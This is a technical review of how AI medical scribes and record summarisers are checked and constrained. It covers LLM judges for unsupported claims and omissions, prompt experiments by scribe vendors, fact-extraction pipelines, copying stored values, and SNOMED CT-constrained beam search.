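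*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of mismatch on a related task. LLM judges decided whether medical chatbots' answers left out something important for the patient's safety. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only about a quarter of cases. For one answer, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge wanted one about conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

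The Augnito study also does not report who the annotators were, how many there were or what instructions they had. If their criteria resembled the second judge's, similar rates would be unsurprising. The team attributes the remaining 1.3-point gap to normal variation between annotators but did not measure that variation.

The study also doesn't show which change lowered the rate, because the team did not test the changes separately. The inference-aware judge had new criteria, the knowledge base and step-by-step instructions, and it could look for support anywhere in the consultation, whereas the strict judge missed links between sections of the note. Most large models can already recognize "emesis" as vomiting, so a better prompt alone might be enough, but a hospital can't tell from these results whether it also needs the medical vocabularies.

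The drop may also come more from accepting paraphrases than from accepting inferences. In the one case the team tabulates, the second judge reversed ten of the strict judge's flags, five on paraphrases or drug names and five on inferences. Few clinicians would object to reversing the first five. The team gives no breakdown for the other 99 transcripts, so the share of the drop that depends on accepting unstated diagnoses is unknown.

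The team cites two claims in the same table, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, as evidence that the second judge still catches real fabrications. But neither claim appears in the note that the study prints for this case. That leaves little evidence that a judge can be lenient towards inference without missing real fabrications. Augnito is also a vendor, and it benefits from a measure that makes AI-written notes look nearly four times as accurate.

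### A diagnosis that nobody stated

In the printed case, a man has had burning pain in his upper stomach for three weeks, mostly after meals and at night. He has taken ibuprofen nearly every day for six months and says his father had stomach problems, possibly ulcers. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to reduce stomach acid and orders a breath test for *H. pylori*, explaining that this bacterium can cause ulcers. When the patient asks whether it is serious, the doctor says they need to do some tests. The doctor never gives a diagnosis, but the assessment in the note begins with "Peptic ulcer disease" and also lists reflux disease.

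A judge has good reason to accept the note's mention of an ulcer. Long-term ibuprofen use is a common cause, and every step in the plan fits a suspected ulcer. Without an assessment, the next doctor would have to work out the reasoning again from the symptoms. If a judge counts this mention as the same kind of error as an invented allergy, its error rate will mix useful reasoning with dangerous mistakes.

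The case against accepting the diagnosis is, first, that nobody yet knows whether the man has an ulcer. The team's table of tiers uses the word "likely", and the team's text calls such entries working diagnoses, but the judge accepted the note without that qualifier. The doctor may also have had a different explanation in mind. Once the doctor signs the note, the diagnosis enters the patient record, and later summaries and checks may treat it as established.

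Another judge follows the opposite rule. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) print its prompt in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to the census, and their company, Composo, uses the judge in production. The judge accepts paraphrase, abbreviations and standard phrases for a normal examination. But in one of the prompt's worked examples, a doctor orders an ECG and a stress test for a patient with chest pain, and the judge is told to flag a note that says "Stable angina, awaiting workup", because the tests are meant to establish the diagnosis. In another example, the doctor says that a sore knee could be a strain or early arthritis, and the judge should accept a note that lists both as possibilities.

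Composo's rule seems better for the ulcer. It allows the note to record a suspicion the doctor expressed, but not to report a test order as a result. It won't settle every case, since clinicians disagree too. In a vendor study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians reached only fair agreement on whether a judge's flags were genuine.

Regulators make a similar distinction. Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, does not treat a scribe as a medical device if its output includes only clinical content that the health professional explicitly stated. A scribe that generates an unstated diagnosis is a device and must be registered before sale, according to GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care*. RACGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions* reports that users told the regulator scribes frequently propose such diagnoses. In England, NHS England's *Medical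 device regulation for ambient voice technology products* also classes products intended to support diagnosis or treatment as medical devices. If a judge simply marks the ulcer as supported, the hospital loses a sign that its scribe may be doing more than transcribing and summarising.

One possible solution, based on the tiers, is to report inferences separately from direct statements. The clinician could then see that the software had inferred the ulcer, and confirm it, delete it or change it to "suspected, tests pending".

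A lenient judge can also invent its own justification. The second judge accepted the note's description of the man as "in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs. Li and colleagues report in their review of LLM judges that several studies have found such hallucinations by evaluators. They also warn that blind spots shared between models can inflate performance scores, since a judge may approve additions it would have made itself.

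The printed note adds two more details that the verdicts in the table do not cover. It gives the man's age as 54, which nobody said, although the doctor was reading from a chart that may have contained it. It records a smoking history of 15 pack-years, equivalent to a pack a day for fifteen years, but the man said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years, not how much.

### When the synonym source is incomplete

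The man calls his blood-pressure drug Zestril, and the note lists lisinopril, its generic name. The strict judge flagged this correct entry. The second judge's prompt has a rule that brand and generic names are always equivalent, but the judge can apply the rule only if it can correctly match brand names to generic ones.

If the drug resource links lisinopril to Zestril, the judge accepts the claim. If the link is missing, the judge relies on what the model learned in training. That will probably be enough for Zestril, an old and common brand, but it may fail for a new drug or one sold in a single country, such as Cetraben, the British emollient that one scribe in the census got wrong. If it does, the judge finds no equivalent in the transcript and wrongly flags the correct generic name, because it is instructed to flag any drug without an equivalent. The verdict for a missing entry should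 be "cannot tell", which neither judge allows.

Overly broad links between drug names can make the judge too lenient. Zestoretic contains lisinopril and a diuretic. A resource that links each brand to its ingredients would connect Zestoretic with lisinopril. If a patient takes Zestoretic, the judge might then accept a note that lists only lisinopril, even though the note omits the diuretic.

Matching names is also risky because the judge stops at the first match. It could accept the thumb splint from the census, for example, without checking whether the clinician had withdrawn the idea.

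### Why judges miss omissions

Both of Augnito's judges start from the claims in the note, so neither can detect facts the note leaves out. Fox and colleagues tested whether LLM judges can find omissions when asked to.

The researchers needed notes in which a particular fact was certainly missing. The usual approach, comparing an AI note with a clinician's, was unreliable. A model-based audit of 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. The researchers therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript, had other models check the list, and repaired the clinician's note until it covered the listed facts. They then made flawed copies of each repaired note, each with one fact removed or one piece of content added or altered.

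Removing a fact completely was difficult because notes repeat facts. Of 126 attempts, 55 failed verification, mostly because the fact was still present or the note no longer read naturally. The final test had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with added or altered content, and 112 repaired originals.

The researchers compared eight judges that combined three choices: whether to check only for support or also for completeness, whether to answer yes or no or give a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or eight times. All eight used the same GPT model with its extended reasoning switched off. For each pair of flawed and original notes, the measure was

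D = P(flawed note scores lower) + ½ P(scores are equal),

so a judge that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The eight judges reached between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. One judge that gave a single score for support and completeness ranked 27% of the omission pairs correctly and gave equal scores to 63%, so D was 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585. In most pairs, removing the fact made no difference to the score.

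In practice a judge gets only one note, with no original to compare it with. The best of the scoring judges flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Two yes-or-no judges flagged over 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about 32% of the complete ones. A Gemini model did better on single notes but, like the others, it was worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content, with D at most 0.68 for omissions and 0.95 or above for the rest.

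The likely reason is that an omission leaves nothing in the note to check. A judge can look up an invented drug's name in the transcript, but nothing in the note prompts it to look for a missing allergy. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, an earlier test outside medicine in which models found insertions in a document far more reliably than deletions. Marking the gaps with placeholders recovered much of the lost performance, but whoever checks a clinical note doesn't know where the gaps are.

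People may not share this weakness. In another cited study, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors, and they caught omissions and false statements at about the same rate.

*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) appears to contradict the pattern. In responses from mental-health chatbots, GPT judges missed 90.7% of hallucinations. The reasoning model o3 found every omission, but only 18.6% of its omission flags were correct, and any judge can reach 100% recall by flagging everything.

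### Turning omissions into questions about single facts

Changing the judge's instructions did little to help it catch omissions. The instructions for Composo's production judge include a line saying that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line lowered the share of notes with omissions that the judge flagged from 16.4% to 13.1%. Explicitly asking the judge to report important omissions raised the share to 25.6%, but the judge also flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

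Replacing the open question "Is anything missing?" with a series of closed ones helped. In the researchers' pipeline, a model first lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes duplicates and unsupported facts and grades the rest by importance. The judge then decides whether the note contains each fact, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

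The last rule matters because an average would hide a single missing fact. With about 38 facts per consultation, one omission lowers the share covered by less than three percentage points. On a held-out part of the test, the rule found 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while a threshold on the average found 7.6% at the same rate of false alarms.

The second method uses a single prompt, written by an automatic optimiser, that has the model list the facts and then check each one. It works only if the model can reason before it answers. The table compares both methods with the best of the eight plain judges on the full test.

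| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | D, omissions | D, added or altered content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plain judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.634 | 0.939 |
| Per-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 0.795 | 0.661 |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% | 0.670 | 0.978 |

The single prompt finds more omissions than the pipeline and costs $0.046 per note instead of $0.45. But it returns only a score, while the pipeline names the missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin, so a clinician can immediately check whether the note records it.

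The pipeline is much worse than the plain judge at detecting false content, because an invented diagnosis doesn't remove any of the facts on the pipeline's list. It needs a separate judge for unsupported claims. The pipeline also missed all 57 omissions in which the fact was missing from its main place but still appeared elsewhere in the note, usually under another heading.

An obvious weakness of these results is that the pipeline finds omissions in much the same way as the researchers created them. Fox and colleagues respond that a simpler fact-listing method with different prompts ranked pairs about as well. Fox, a physician, also reviewed ten disagreements without knowing which judge had produced which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline's verdict in all ten. He was reviewing his own study, however, and Composo sells evaluation tools.

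The settings did not transfer to real notes from the census. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of notes with a verified omission, but also 22.4% of notes in which the census had found no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the census missed. After the researchers adjusted its threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others, so a hospital would have to calibrate the prompt on its own notes.

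### How a shorter note can win

If a study counts only unsupported claims, a method can improve its result by producing shorter notes. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a note with n claims has at least one unsupported claim with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 33% for 40 claims and 18% for 20. Halving the length nearly halves the share of notes with an unsupported claim, although the model is no more accurate.

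Counting errors per claim corrects for length only if the model drops claims at random. A cautious model would drop the riskiest ones first, and in the extreme case an empty note would contain no unsupported claims. For example, a draft with 40 claims, 2 of them unsupported, has a fact precision of 95%. A rewrite that keeps the 25 safest claims may reach 100%, but it loses 13 true statements. If one of them was the patient's penicillin allergy, the rewrite is more dangerous than the draft.

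A judge that cannot detect omissions will rate the rewrite higher. It would also pass the census note that gave advice for gastroenteritis without naming the condition, as long as the advice matched the transcript.

The Augnito team warns that if developers train or prompt models to satisfy a very strict judge, the models may stop writing useful diagnoses. The team did not test this, but the concern is reasonable because leaving the assessment blank is the surest way to avoid a flag on it.

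Length alone does not show whether a note has lost anything important. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study in which AI scribes were associated with shorter notes, and points out that the shorter notes could mean either greater efficiency or missing clinical content.

Rewarding completeness alone would encourage a model to pad its notes with minor details. When Fox and colleagues let their pipeline flag missing facts of secondary importance as well as critical ones, it caught 59.0% of the notes that had an omission but also flagged 35.7% of the complete ones, because good notes routinely leave out minor details. To compare two methods fairly, a study therefore has to count both unsupported claims and clinically important omissions in notes from the same consultations, and report how long the notes are.

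## Changing the prompt and the workflow

Changing a model's instructions, or the steps around it, is cheaper than retraining the model, and a vendor can do it in an afternoon. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 configurations of these instructions and steps, and 50 doctors counted the hallucinations and omissions in the notes. Across all configurations, the doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and rated 84 of them (44%) as major. They also marked 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as wrongly left out, and rated 17% of these as major.

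These rates come from GPT-4-32k-0613, a 2023 version of GPT-4. The comparisons between prompts are more useful today than the rates, although the same change may affect a newer model differently.

All the authors worked for Tortus, a London company that sells an AI scribe, and one was its chief executive. They started with the prompts that the company's product already used.

### How the doctors counted errors

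Each configuration, which the researchers call an experiment, produced 25 notes. Nearly all the consultations came from PriMock57, the British recordings with actors also used in the census of three scribes. Two doctors annotated each note on CREOLA, a web platform the company built for this task. For every sentence in the note, CREOLA highlighted the closest matches in the transcript, and the doctors decided whether the transcript supported the sentence. They then went through the transcript in the same way and marked any clinically relevant sentence the note left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

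An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Two authors then scored the risk of the major errors from 1 to 5, combining how likely an error is with how much harm it could do. In the scoring table in the study's 2024 preprint (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues), an error that could kill one patient scores 3 if its likelihood is medium and 2 if it is very low (under 1%). But 25 notes are too few to show that an error is that rare. Even if none of them contains the error, the true share of notes with it could be as high as 11%.

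### What the model invented

Fabrications, statements with no basis in the transcript, made up 43% of the hallucinations. The preprint's examples include an urgent referral to the emergency department that nobody had mentioned. Another 30% were negations, which deny something the patient said. One note recorded "No other significant symptoms" although the patient had reported tiredness and feeling hot. In 17% the model mixed up separate topics, for example by giving a cough and a later shortness of breath the same start date. The remaining 10% gave a cause that the doctor had not stated, such as describing chest pain as "possibly stress related".

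The doctors applied a fairly strict standard to inference. They counted one assessment as a minor hallucination because nobody had said it aloud, even though the annotator called it accurate. Some other minor ratings look lenient. One was for a note stating that a patient had never been in hospital, when she had attended because of a peanut allergy, which the next doctor might well want to know about.

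Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the section on what colleagues and patients should do next. The published percentages (21% in the plan, 10.5% in the assessment, 5.2% in the symptoms) add up to much less than 100, so they seem to be shares of all 191 hallucinations. If so, about 40 of the 84 major ones were in the plan. Of the major omissions, 55% concerned the current complaint, 35% the patient's history (including medication and allergies), and only 10% the plan.

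### From sentences to notes

A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but a doctor signs whole notes. The 450 notes had 29 sentences on average. By the same formula that showed how shorter notes can win, the probability that a note of this length contains at least one hallucination is

1 − 0.9853²⁹ ≈ 35%.

Major hallucinations alone occur in 0.65% of sentences, which works out to at least one in 17% of notes. At these rates, a doctor who signed 20 notes a day would encounter eight or nine hallucinated sentences, three or four of them major.

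The formula assumes that one hallucination in a note does not make another more likely. That is probably wrong, since one misinterpreted part of a conversation may lead to several false sentences. If errors cluster in this way, the same number of errors affects fewer notes. With two hallucinated sentences in each affected note, the share of notes affected would be 21% instead of 35%.

Changing the unit alone can therefore turn 1.47% into a figure more than twenty times as high, which is one reason published rates differ so much. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, gives a range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The census also counted omissions, so the closeness of its 31.3% to the 35% doesn't mean that scribes haven't improved since 2023.

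The 1.47% hallucination rate also pools good prompts with bad ones, so it doesn't describe any one product. The 450 notes include 25 that clinicians wrote for comparison. One failed workflow produced 54 hallucinations, over a quarter of the total. Without that workflow, the rate would be about 1.1%, assuming its notes were of average length.

### Which prompt changes helped

Asgari and colleagues' main comparison between prompts changed several things at once, although they had wanted to change one at a time. In Experiment 3, they told the model that every decision was "life or death", forbade it to add anything the transcript didn't mention, and gave it a template. In Experiment 8, they kept the prohibition but dropped the dramatic language, and replaced the template with a more detailed SOAP format that let the model give a problem's status as "unknown". They also added style rules requiring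 the model to record all important negative findings, list each drug with its dose, frequency and indication, and always state whether the patient has drug allergies.

The table compares these two prompts with Experiment 5, in which the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. Each row covers 25 notes.

| Configuration | Major hallucinations | Minor hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
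|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3: structured prompt | 4 | 5 | 24 | 114 |
| Experiment 8: new template and style rules | 1 | 7 | 10 | 74 |
| Experiment 5: facts extracted first | 25 | 29 | 47 | 188 |

*The Shell*, a TORTUS product page, advertises the fall in major hallucinations from 4 to 1 as a 75% reduction. But that figure is based on only five events. If the two prompts were equally good, five events would still split at least this unevenly between them more than a third of the time. Minor hallucinations rose from 5 to 7, so the total fell only from 9 to 8.

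The fall in omissions is more convincing. A split as uneven as 24 to 10 would occur by chance about 2% of the time, and the drop in minor omissions is even clearer. These calculations again treat errors as independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater. One would also expect the new rules to reduce omissions, because they name the facts the note must contain.

Another series of experiments had similar results. The model had to fill in the named fields of a form, which a record system can import more easily than free text. Over three revisions, the researchers added the same style rules and restricted the headings the model could use. Between the first version, Experiment 6, and the last, Experiment 11, major omissions fell from 61 to zero and minor ones from 130 to 54. Hallucinations went from 4 to 3, two of them major, but this difference is too small to be evidence of a change.

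All these prompts, including the worst-performing ones, forbade the model to add information, so comparing them doesn't show how much the prohibition helps, only that hallucinations still occur with it in place. The new rules may also carry a risk. If nobody asks about allergies during a visit, an instruction always to state whether the patient has any could lead the model to write "no known allergies". The prompt's instruction to write "not mentioned" where information is missing is meant to prevent this, but the study did not test that case separately.

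The researchers picked Experiments 8 and 11 as the best based on the same consultations they had used to refine the prompts, so new consultations would probably produce more errors. Experiment 16, a later template-based method, did worse than Experiment 8 on major hallucinations and minor omissions.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best configurations make fewer errors than people do. They cite an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note, but they compare those totals with only their own major errors. With minor errors included, Experiment 8 had 0.3 hallucinations and 3.4 omissions per note, so its advantage on omissions is slight. The two studies also used different annotators. In Experiment 17, where Asgari and colleagues made their own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

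### Extracting facts before writing

Experiment 5 produced the clearest result in the study. Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25, a difference that would occur by chance about once in 10,000 times, and all the other error counts rose too. The researchers abandoned the method without assessing its clinical safety.

Extracting the facts first had seemed reasonable, since a list of short facts is easier to check than a conversation. The likely problem is that the model wrote the note from the list alone. If the extraction step drops the word "not", or separates a symptom from its date, the model can't use the conversation to correct the error. The list also leaves gaps between facts, which a model may fill with plausible links.

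A method from Corti, another scribe vendor, shows a milder form of the same effect. *FactsR* (Hansen, Krogsbøll and colleagues, 2025) extracts facts during the consultation, has a model check and refine each one, and generates the note from the facts alone. On the 57 PriMock57 consultations, an automated comparison found support in the transcript for 92.2% of the statements in these notes, compared with 97.1% when the model wrote directly from the transcript. The FactsR notes were slightly more complete and more concise when measured against a physician's note. The physicians' own notes also scored 92.2% for support, so some of the unsupported statements may be ordinary clinical shorthand or errors in the automated comparison.

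More recent work suggests that extraction can help if the model still has the transcript when it writes the note. *ASCRIBE* (Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues, 2026) had a model list the facts of a Thai consultation, quote the words that supported each fact, and grade its clinical importance. The model then wrote the note in the same pass, with both the list and the transcript available. In a test on 44 real consultations from a Thai clinic, switching from a standard prompt to this method raised the share of note statements with support from 92.5% to 98.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 86.6% to 89.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of clinically important facts included in the notes rose by about ten percentage points for both models. Simply asking Gemini to reason step by step lowered its share of supported statements to 84.7%.

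This doesn't prove that access to the transcript made the difference, because the models are also about three years newer than the one Asgari and colleagues used. The completeness score may also favour the method, because the researchers, most of whom work for the Thai company Looloo Health, measured completeness against facts that another model had extracted with their own prompts. They scored it with an LLM judge that they had validated against a single physician. Still, a developer who wants an extraction step has good reason to give the model the original conversation when it writes.

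### Copying stored values instead of generating them

Prompts and human review are also the usual safeguards for summaries of patient records. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (Nakano and Imura, 2026) applied the error categories from Asgari and colleagues to 11 AI-written drafts at a hospital in Kyoto. The prompt divided each summary into nine defined segments. Nine of the 11 drafts had at least one error, and the two raters, who also ran the study, counted 19 hallucinations and one omission. The sample is tiny, and the vendor did not disclose the model. The hospital required a therapist to correct every draft. For past illnesses, the software only listed candidates, and the therapist chose which to include.

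A team at Taipei Medical University went further and withheld one kind of information from the model. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu et al., 2026) describes a system in three Taiwanese hospitals that drafts the document a nurse passes to the next shift. For each section, the software retrieves the relevant data from the hospital's records and sends them to Gemini 1.5 Pro with a prompt written for that section. Every prompt instructs the model to use only the data provided and not to introduce new values, assumptions or inferences. A nurse then reviews, corrects and confirms the draft.

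During development, the model sometimes reported an average body temperature that appeared nowhere in the record. A language model can easily add an average to a list of readings, and a nurse would have to compare it with the list to notice that it was invented. The team tightened the prompts and required the review, but judged the remaining risk for vital signs clinically unacceptable. The system now displays the stored vital signs directly, and the model no longer processes them.

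Chen and colleagues do not report how often the temperature error occurred, so their decision is a clinical judgement, not based on a measured comparison. It is also unclear how well the nurses' review worked. Nurses edited 51% to 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month, but the team did not record whether an edit corrected an error, added something or changed the wording. Completing a handover document took 1.2 to 2.5 minutes per patient on average, down from 3.5 to 4.3 minutes in the single month measured before the change. The system is meant to save this time, but doing so leaves little time to check every number against the record.

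The team's reasoning applies to more than vital signs. Hospitals store many facts as structured data, with separate fields for a value, its unit and its time, or for a drug, its dose and its frequency. Ordinary software can copy these fields into a template without inventing numbers, and can do simple calculations on them. The published prompts have the model mark laboratory results as high or low against a reference range, which a single line of code could do reliably. The model would then write only the parts that need language, such as a summary of a radiology report. The Taiwanese team found the model more reliable for such text, although they did not measure this.

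A general ban on inference is hard to apply to every section. One of the prompts is for generating nursing recommendations, including priorities and monitoring requirements, from the patient's data. These recommendations are inferences that no stored field contains, so a nurse has to judge them on their merits.

Copying has to cover the whole document to be effective. If the software inserts the correct temperature in a table but the model writes a different one in the paragraph below, the reader may trust the wrong one. The designer can instruct the model to leave such values out of its text, and have software check any number or drug name that still appears there against the copied fields. When the allergy field is empty, the document should say "no allergies recorded", because "no allergies" would be a new claim.

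The method covers less of an AI scribe's note because much of the information exists only in the conversation. When one scribe in the census halved a paracetamol dose, there may have been no stored prescription to copy. If the clinician enters the prescription before signing, the software can copy the dose from there. Copied values can also be out of date, but showing the date of each entry at least gives the clinician a reason to ask. An allergy that the patient first mentions during the visit will not be in the stored list, so the note has to show it separately as patient-reported until the clinician confirms it.

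## Restricting a summary to concepts from a medical ontology

Copying stored values works only for facts that are in a structured field. For the rest of the text, software can use an ontology such as SNOMED CT to influence the model's choice of words as it writes. *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries* (Mehenni and Zouaq, 2024) describes such a system. In summaries of hospital stays, the share of medical concepts that did not appear in the patient's notes fell from 45.7% to 38.0% with one model, but only from 45.4% to 43.8% with another. These are early results from small models.

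### How beam search works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The simplest procedure, greedy search, always takes the most probable token and cannot go back if that choice leads to a poor sentence. Beam search keeps several partial texts, or beams. At each step it extends every beam with likely tokens, ranks the results by total probability and keeps the best few. Diverse beam search also divides the beams into groups and penalises a group for repeating another group's choices.

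A program can change how beam search ranks candidate sequences. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) explains that a hard constraint gives every invalid continuation a probability of zero, so beam search can only produce valid sequences. *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (2026), a study of customs codes, cites a medical example in which a model reads death certificates and can only output valid ICD-10 codes. A hard constraint suits codes because the list of valid ones is finite, but clinical prose needs many words that no ontology contains. Mehenni and Zouaq therefore use a soft constraint, a score that moves a candidate up or down the ranking without forbidding any word.

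### From a patient's notes to a specialist's summary

The system starts with MedCAT, a program that finds medical terms in text and links them to SNOMED CT concepts. For each concept found in a note, the language model must summarise in one short sentence what the note contains about it, or answer "N/A" if there is nothing. The prompt also lists the properties that define the concept in SNOMED CT. For an electrocardiogram, these include the heart and the recording device.

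The ontology affects how the model writes these extracts. After every ten tokens, MedCAT tags the new text in each of ten beams, and the system computes three scores. Let b be the concept in the prompt, T the new tokens, C the set of concepts in T, and A(c) the ancestors of concept c in the hierarchy. R(b) is the set of concepts that define b, R′(b) is the same definition in words, B is the beam's text and N is the clinical note. ROUGE-2 measures how many pairs of adjacent words two texts share. With the settings that the researchers chose, the scores are

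H = 3 · (1/|C|) · Σ [b ∈ A(c)]

P = 10 · Σ [c ∈ R(b)] / (|C| · |R(b)|) + ROUGE-2(T, R′(b))

S = 10 · ROUGE-2(B, N)

beam score = log softmax(H + P + S).

The sums run over the concepts in C, and a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The softmax turns the beams' totals into positive shares that add up to 1.

The hierarchy score H is higher for concepts that are kinds of b, such as pneumonia when the prompt is about diseases. The property score P is higher for concepts that help define b. SNOMED CT defines fever by a body temperature above the reference range, so an extract about fever gets a higher P if it mentions body temperature. Only the similarity score S compares the text with this patient's note.

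The next step, pruning, adapts the result to a specialty. The system finds concepts that are unusually frequent in a category of notes, such as nursing notes or radiology reports. It keeps only extracts about the 30 most frequent concepts and those up to two levels below them in the hierarchy. Finally, the same language model turns the remaining extracts into running text. Mehenni and Zouaq describe the beam scoring only for the extracts, so the model could still add unsupported details in this last step.

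### How much the method helped

The researchers tested the system on 400 randomly chosen admissions from MIMIC-III, with over 3,000 notes. The task was to write the Brief Hospital Course. They used Phi-3 and Zephyr, two small models with 3.5 and 7 billion parameters. If G is the set of concepts that MedCAT finds in the generated summary and M the set it finds in the notes, the hallucination score is

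HS = |G − M| / |G|,

the share of the summary's concepts that the notes lack. An adjusted score also accepts concepts that appear in the clinicians' own summary.

| Model and method | Hallucination score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, single prompt | 45.70% | 38.68% |
| Phi-3, constrained extraction | 38.47% | 33.54% |
| Phi-3, constrained extraction and pruning | 37.95% | 33.08% |
| Zephyr, single prompt | 45.43% | 41.60% |
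| Zephyr, constrained extraction | 45.00% | 41.18% |
| Zephyr, constrained extraction and pruning | 43.76% | 40.39% |

The full method lowered Phi-3's score by 17% in relative terms and Zephyr's by 4%. It is unclear how much of this reduction comes from the ontology-based beam scores, because the baseline wrote the whole summary from one prompt, while the new system prompted the model with many narrow questions, which might reduce errors on its own. The table has no version that uses the narrow questions with ordinary decoding.

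To isolate the effect of decoding, a separate test used a general-purpose entailment model to check 1,000 extracts against their notes. For Phi-3, the average entailment score was 0.83 with greedy search, 0.85 with diverse beam search and 0.90 with the ontology-based scores. For Zephyr, the figures were 0.83, 0.87 and 0.90. The ontology-based scores improved on diverse beam search by 0.03 to 0.05, but Mehenni and Zouaq warn that the entailment model had no medical training.

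The method uses MedCAT both to guide the generated text and to compute the hallucination score, so it may partly favour wording that MedCAT recognises. A score of 45.7% also does not mean that nearly half the concepts were false. Accepting concepts from the clinicians' summaries lowers the Phi-3 baseline's score by 7 points, almost as much as the method does. Like the entity count that Shing and colleagues used, the score ignores negation.

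The researchers also did not measure omissions, although pruning discards material by design. A summary for ECG specialists could lose a drug allergy because ECG reports rarely mention allergies. No clinician assessed the summaries. The method also requires a lot of computation because it runs a separate beam search for every concept in every note.

### A larger test in 2025

In the master's thesis *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries*, Mehenni (2025) revised the method to include the language model's probability for each beam in the ranking. The new score is a weighted average of that probability and softmax(H + P + S). Mehenni tested the revised method on 5,005 notes from 775 admissions, using four Llama-based models, two of which had medical training.

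An LLM judge, Prometheus-2, compared pairs of extracts from the same note and picked the better-supported one. The ontology-based method won 58% to 81% of comparisons against greedy search, depending on the model. Against diverse beam search, it won 54%, 57% and 63% of comparisons with three models, but only 48% with the fourth, a medical model.

The second part of the thesis introduces MedHal, a benchmark for detecting medical hallucinations. The judge, Prometheus-2, recognised only 37% of MedHal's factual statements as factual. Choosing between two extracts may be easier than judging one statement, but the win rates need confirmation from clinicians.

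Mehenni also tested the three scores separately and together on 100 notes. The hierarchy score had the largest effect. The similarity score, the only one that uses the note, did more to keep extracts on topic than to keep them faithful. The property score added little, because few SNOMED CT concepts have the defining properties it needs.

Rewarding text that contains the right kind of concept also makes the model less likely to answer "N/A". Mehenni acknowledges that the method can produce irrelevant answers when a concept is absent from the note, but presents one case as a success. For a question about diseases, the other two decoding methods produced "N/A", while the new one reported a low-grade fever and "incision site infections (CDI)" on the buttock and breast. In nursing notes, "CDI" commonly stands for "clean, dry and intact", which describes a wound that is healing well. This reading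 is uncertain because the note could not be printed in the thesis. If it is right, the method reported healthy incisions as infected, and the hierarchy score would have favored this error because an infection is a disease.

### Valid concepts and supported concepts

A validity gate admits a concept if it exists in the ontology and, sometimes, only if it is also the right type. A source gate also requires the concept to appear in the source. The difference matters when a scribe substitutes one drug for another, as in a note where Fox and colleagues found that a patient's ibuprofen had been replaced with nifedipine. Nifedipine has its own SNOMED CT concept, so it passes a validity gate even though the patient never took it.

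| Source | Draft | Validity gate | Source gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes ibuprofen | Takes nifedipine | Admits | Blocks |
| Takes ibuprofen | Takes a drug that does not exist | Blocks | Blocks |
| Mother had diabetes | Patient has diabetes | Admits | Admits |
| Takes a new drug that the ontology lacks | Takes the same drug | Blocks | Blocks, unless it also compares the words |

The Montréal method combines the two ideas. It takes the concepts for its prompts from the notes, so no prompt would be about nifedipine if only ibuprofen appeared there. But a prompt may be about drugs in general, and both names then get the same hierarchy score. The similarity score is higher for ibuprofen, though probably not by much. With the common variant of ROUGE-2 that balances precision and recall, a 15-word extract copied from a 500-word note gets about 0.55. Changing the drug name in the middle breaks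 two word pairs and lowers this to about 0.47. After the softmax, the correct extract would have only about 8% more weight than the wrong one. If the language model gave nifedipine a much higher probability, such a small difference would not prevent the error.

A gap in the ontology could do more harm. Suppose it lacks Cetraben, which appeared wrongly as cetirizine in another note in the census. A beam with the correct name gets no hierarchy points for it, while a beam with cetirizine can get 3, so the cetirizine beam can have nearly twenty times the weight after the softmax. The soft constraint still allows the unlisted drug, but it can push the model towards a listed one that the patient does not take.

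Validity gates make more sense when there is no source. *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (Challa, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied one to invented lung cancer records intended as training data. Each record had to have all its fields filled in, contain at least one SNOMED CT concept and follow the rules of cancer staging. Of 512 records, 148 failed because of missing or empty fields. The ontology check removed another 24, all generated by the same model, and the staging check removed none.

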